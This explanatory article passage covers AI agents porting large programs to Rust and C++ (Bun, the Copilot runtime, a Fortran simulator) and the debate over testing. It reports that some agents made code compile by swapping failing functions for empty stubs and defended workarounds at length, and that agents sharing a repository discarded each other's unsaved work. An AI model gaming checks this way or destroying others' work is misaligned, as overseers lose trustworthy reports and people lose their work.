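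The two smallest repositories have the highest rates, and both are fairly new. But neither age nor size alone can explain the order, because Aspire, begun in 2023, has the lowest rate, and the decades-old Roslyn compiler ranks third although it is four times Aspire's size.

Differences in what teams assign and how soon they give up on an attempt are a more likely explanation than heavy use, but the post doesn't break down tasks for the other repositories. Aspire's team adopted the agent early and used it heavily, so it may have tried more tasks that were unlikely to work. Heavy use doesn't always lower the rate, though, since the agent opened an even larger share of the pull requests in csharp-sdk.

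Toub reports that half of the agent's pull requests in csharp-sdk were finished within 17.4 hours, compared with 50 hours in the runtime, and that fewer needed human commits (32.6 against 45.1 percent). Some of the same engineers work on both repositories. Many changes in csharp-sdk implement a written specification that defines correct behaviour, while in the runtime the agent often has to infer it from old code.

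Reviewers also left ten times as many comments per changed line in the runtime. Some of those comments were surely about mistakes that agents would not have made in a simpler codebase. Others may reflect stricter review, because a fault in the runtime can affect every program that uses .NET.

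## Moving whole codebases to another language

A port rewrites a program in another language without changing its behaviour. Copilot needed less help in the .NET repository where many changes follow a written specification. In a port, the old program can serve as the specification, because anyone can run it to see what the new version should do. Low scores on large projects in *RepoMod-Bench* suggest that size is still an obstacle.

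In 2026, Anthropic, GitHub and Mistral, which all sell coding agents, each reported a successful port of a large program, with engineers directing the agents.

| | Bun (Anthropic) | Copilot runtime (GitHub) | Reservoir simulator (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 535,496 lines of Zig | TypeScript | 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 |
| New code | About 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | C++ |
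| Time | 11 days to the merge | About 14.5 weeks | – |
| Cost of model use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | – |
| Merged as | One change | 128 pull requests | One module at a time |
| Check on behaviour | Existing tests | Existing tests | Comparison with the old program's numbers |

### Bun's porting guide and trial run

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, installs packages, bundles files and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it.

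*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun mixes JavaScript values, which a garbage collector frees, with memory that the Zig code has to free by hand. This kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. Sumner estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers a year, so the team would never have done it.

Sumner used Claude Code with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He decided at the start to have the agents port the whole program at once, which avoided writing temporary code to connect the two languages. He also decided to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible and leave tidying for later, so that reviewers could compare the files side by side and the team would recognise its own code.

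Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then had it write a porting guide based on that discussion. The guide is about 600 lines long, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. One rule lets agents reorder code to satisfy the compiler but forbids raw pointers (memory addresses that the compiler doesn't check) used only to silence an error.

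The guide couldn't specify how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which Rust's compiler requires and Zig code doesn't record. Agents therefore traced every field of every data structure through the program and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents checked each proposal for mistakes, and the results went into a table that all later agents could read.

Sumner next ran a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it against the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. He kept this division of labour for the rest of the port. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning, and their only job was to find faults.

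About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the repository began running Git commands that set aside or discarded unsaved work, including each other's. Sumner banned those commands and divided the job among four copies with 16 agents each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of that code worked yet.

### From compiler errors to passing tests

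Rust compiles code in units called crates, and two crates can't depend on each other. Bun's Zig code was a single unit, so the agents had to untangle many circular dependencies to divide it into about 100 crates. The split revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Gergely gives the number as 1,600 in a heading but quotes Sumner's 16,000 in the passage below it. The agents made 1,610 commits at this stage, which may explain the smaller number.

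For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler once, sorted the errors by file and gave them to the agents as a list of tasks. Gergely says this stage took about 12 hours.

Some agents followed the instruction to make everything compile by replacing failing functions with empty ones. Others added long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

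The agents then got Bun to start, repaired its commands one by one, and worked through the tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, all the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests.

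About 92 percent of the input tokens were text the model had recently processed. Without the discount on such text, the port would have cost far more than $165,000.

### A double free that compiled

One error the reviewers caught involved libuv, a C library that Bun uses to exchange data with other programs through channels called pipes. To close a pipe, Bun gives libuv the pipe's address. Libuv closes the pipe a moment later and then calls a function in Bun that frees the memory.

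This arrangement works in Zig because Zig frees nothing automatically. In the agent's Rust version, the variable that owned the pipe went out of scope immediately after the request to close the pipe, so Rust freed the pipe's memory. Libuv still had the address of that memory, and Bun's function then freed the same memory a second time.

The Rust compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does with an address. A reviewing agent noticed the problem from the changed lines alone. The fix was to call `Box::leak`, which stops Rust from freeing the pipe, so only Bun's function frees it.

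Rust's guarantees are weakest where the program interacts with C libraries. Code that follows a raw pointer or calls a C function has to be marked `unsafe`, and the compiler doesn't check that those operations are safe. In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the keyword and about 27,000 lines inside unsafe blocks. Those lines are about 3.5 percent of the roughly 780,000 total, which Sumner rounds to 4 percent. There could be fewer than 13,000 unsafe blocks, because the keyword has other uses, such as marking functions that are unsafe to call.

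### What the tests missed

The port introduced 19 known regressions. Sumner says the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Before AI agents translated Bun from Zig to Rust, its development server registered a file inside an `assert`, a statement that checks an assumption. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the registration always ran. The agents translated it as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version that users get. This removed the registration too, so live page updates failed in some React projects, though not in debug builds.

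In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. The lower limit also exposed an old bug in the Zig code, which wrote one position past the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have overwritten other memory without warning, but the Rust version stopped with an error.

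More defects turned up in unsafe code. *2026 W20*, kt3k's (2026) log for the week of the merge, lists a serious fault in one of Bun's data structures, which the team fixed while introducing Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and detects violations of the language's memory rules.

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy. Prisma, a company that hosts TypeScript applications, chose a preview of the Rust version for its public beta after memory leaks and connection failures in the old version. The stable release, Bun 1.4, followed on 20 August, about 15.6 weeks after the port began. This was slightly longer than the Copilot port took, but the team was also adding features during that time.

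The list of 19 regressions dates from 8 July, six weeks before the stable release, so it doesn't include any that users of that release found. The release notes from Bun (2026) mention over 2,900 fixed issues, but that figure covers all changes since version 1.3.0, not just the port. Sumner's count of 128 old bugs that no longer occur is a better guide to the port's effect.

### The Copilot runtime in 128 pull requests

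*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the runtime's move from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime is the harness behind Copilot's command-line agent and several other products. It manages sessions, runs tools and calls the models. Toub also analysed Copilot's pull requests in the .NET runtime.

GitHub replaced the Copilot runtime piece by piece. The old and new parts worked together through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), so the team could keep releasing new versions throughout. The team ran the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, against each replacement (Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026).

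Toub divided large pieces among agents, each with its own copy of the code and its own branch. The part that coordinates sessions took 15 such agents. Toub estimates that before agents existed, the port would have taken a whole team a year or two.

Toub led the port, while colleagues built the connections to other languages and reviewed the code. GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, which is true only in a narrow sense, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). No person read all 800,000 lines. Dividing the port into 128 pull requests made it easier to test and undo, but the pull requests were not easy to read because they added more than 6,000 lines of Rust on average.

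In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when an application loaded it directly. Loading it directly was still optional in October, so most users didn't get the larger speedup.

### A simulator with no tests

Mistral's client, a European energy operator, had a program that simulates underground reservoirs. The program had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

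Fortran 77 programs usually keep their data in COMMON blocks, areas of memory that the whole program shares. Undeclared variables get a type from their first letter, so a misspelt name silently creates a new variable. To illustrate the difficulty of translation, Mistral gives a short routine that calculates gas density from a table. The Fortran version takes its position in the table from a shared variable, `IV`, which the routine never sets. The C++ version looks up the position from the pressure. The two give the same answer only if the rest of the Fortran program always sets `IV` correctly, and nobody can confirm that by comparing the two routines line by line.

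Before translating anything, Mistral built what it calls a parity harness. Agents added code to the Fortran program to save its data at chosen points during a run. The client's reservoir engineers, who knew which intermediate values mattered, chose some of these points. A test framework then loaded the saved data into the C++ version and compared the results. In one run, the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, and the C++ module had to produce the same number.

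A simulator's final output depends on thousands of steps, so an agent that can compare only that output has to search the entire program for the cause of a mismatch. If it also has intermediate values saved at the start and end of each module, it can test each module separately.

Mistral also had more than a hundred agents document the old program. They began with the routines that call no others and worked upwards, so each agent could build on descriptions of the lower-level routines.

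In the first attempt at the port, each Fortran routine went to one agent, and the agents worked alone for a week. The result ran, but the COMMON blocks had become global data in C++ and the jumps between numbered lines were still there. Mistral rejected it as Fortran in C++ syntax. The second attempt used planner, coder, tester and reviewer agents for each module. The code was much better, but the agents sometimes stalled on a bug after trying a few fixes. In the third, an engineer ran a similar team of agents one module at a time and stepped in when they got stuck.

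The first attempt failed because it did not produce code that new developers could maintain, which Mistral's client wanted. Bun's port did not have to meet that standard, because Sumner wanted Rust that looked like the old Zig code and planned to improve it later. A port can therefore reproduce the old behaviour perfectly and still leave most of the modernisation undone.

### Tests as a specification

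All three ports depended on a check that could run against both the old and the new program. Many test suites can't, because they call the program's functions directly. If somebody moved the invoicing program from Python to Rust, a Python test that imports `to_cents` would fail because the Python function would be gone, but a test that gives the program an order and reads the printed invoice would work on both versions.

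Bun had an advantage because its tests are TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs. The agents could therefore use the same test files before and after the port.

Where no such tests exist, the old program can supply the expected answers. The invoicing team could run a thousand past orders through both versions and compare the invoices. The comparison misses any case that the past orders don't contain, such as a total that ends in an exact half. It also treats the old program's mistakes as correct, so a port that fixed the original 90.06 would fail. Companies often want a port to reproduce the old program's mistakes, as with old COBOL systems, but somebody has to decide whether it should.

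Developers outside the AI companies have used the same method. Kling (2026) used Claude Code and Codex to move part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, and required byte-for-byte identical output from both versions. In *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust*, a developer reports that the new runtime passes the OCaml compiler's own unmodified tests. Both ports are better evidence for the method than the companies' reports, since neither developer was promoting an agent, but they are much smaller than the Bun and Copilot ports.

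### Andrew Kelley's objection

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests. Sumner left Zig because of a long list of bugs that the tests had missed. Kelley sees no reason to expect the same tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of code that no person has reviewed.

Tests that missed bugs in the original program can still check a port, because they only need to catch places where the new program behaves differently. An old bug that survives leaves users no worse off. Bun's port from Zig to Rust also had other checks. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors of the kind that the tests had missed in Zig, two agents reviewed every change, and Sumner read much of the code beside the original. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on these grounds, as a careful procedure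 that used AI to do more.

But the 19 regressions got through all of these checks, so Kelley was right that passing the tests wasn't enough. Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, and the early evidence from production is good. It is harder to know how many faults remain in the unsafe code, where the compiler gives less protection and a bug may appear only under unusual timing.

Kelley also disputes how much of Bun's improvement came from Rust. Sumner credits the 2 to 5 percent gain in speed to an optimisation that works across Rust and C++ code, but Kelley replies that Zig already supported it. Much of the work that made Bun's program file smaller was unrelated to the language, and in the stable release the macOS version is about 1 MB larger than before. Sumner gives no compile times for the Rust version. Kelley reports that the Zig compiler, a program of roughly the same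 size, builds from scratch in 16 seconds.

On a forum for Zig developers, in a thread also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one commenter argues that $165,000 is not the price of a finished rewrite. The commenter's reasoning is that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in normal Rust style, and Bun will have to spend more to get there. Sumner agrees that this cleanup remains to be done. They disagree about whether it counts as part of the port, but a company comparing prices should include it.

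Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, rejects the complaint that the port was easy because the agents had an old program to copy. He thinks the important part is the checking system, and that agents could build complex new software the same way if somebody built such a system for it. The ports don't test this claim, because the old program supplied the right answers in each of them.

### One engineer, one month, one million lines

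In December 2025, Galen Hunt of Microsoft advertised a job on a team that aimed to remove all of the company's C and C++ code by 2030. The team's guiding goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Four days later, Hunt added that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

Arie van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, responded in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*. Van Deursen considers it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise systems of several million lines in months. The main worry is that boards of banks and government agencies will believe it and put off work on their old systems. Van Deursen advises them to do five things now:

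- separate the system into parts that they can replace one at a time
- make sure that somebody understands what the system should do
- make the code more uniform
- build up the tests, using the old system to generate them
- arrange to run old and new parts side by side and compare the results

Bun's port beat Hunt's pace five months later. It covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, a rate of about 1.5 million lines per engineer per month. But Bun already had the tests, and Sumner understood the system better than anyone. The other two ports also followed parts of van Deursen's list. GitHub replaced one piece at a time, and Mistral used the old program to generate its checks and had agents recover the lost documentation first. The ports undermine van Deursen's doubts about speed but support the advice about preparation. Most old business systems still need that preparation. Gergely gives similar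 conditions for repeating Bun's result: a motivated engineer who knows the code, very strong tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the outcome.

The pace also depends on how much of the code a person reads. In *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, Danjou describes moving a Python program to Rust in pull requests of a few hundred lines, each small enough to review in one sitting. The agent could have written the code in a few days, but the port took three to four weeks because Danjou read every change. Sumner and Toub avoided this delay by leaving most of the line-by-line reading to agents, which is reasonable when the tests are as thorough as Bun's but much riskier otherwise.

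### What the ports say about Rust

Rust is the most common target among these ports. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), another case from Microsoft, describes moving the product's runtime from Python to Rust while it was in use. Rust appeals for agent-driven ports because of its compiler, whose error messages gave Bun's 64 agents thousands of small, precise tasks. Bun also benefited from Rust's automatic memory cleanup. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the old version used 6,745 MB and the Rust version used 609 MB.

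None of this shows that agents write Rust better than other languages. On benchmarks of real issues, Rust scores range from the highest of any language to the lowest. A port is also a different kind of task from fixing a bug in an established Rust project, because the agent has the complete old program to work from and doesn't need to work out what the user wants. Much of Bun's new code also keeps the structure of the Zig original, so it is weak evidence of how well agents handle the ownership patterns that experienced Rust programmers use.

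Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer quoted by Willison, concludes more broadly from Bun that projects can now change languages in a week or two and that Rust is replaceable. If he is right, the choice of language matters less than it did. But his claim depends on projects having tests like Bun's, and nobody has shown it to be true by porting the same program to several languages and comparing the cost.

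The published cases also can't provide a success rate, because a company has good reason to publicise a port that worked and little reason to describe one it abandoned. The closest thing to a failure in these accounts is Mistral's first two attempts. Sumner had unusual advantages, including early access to the model and an employer that sells the tokens. A team that pays list prices has to budget for attempts it discards.
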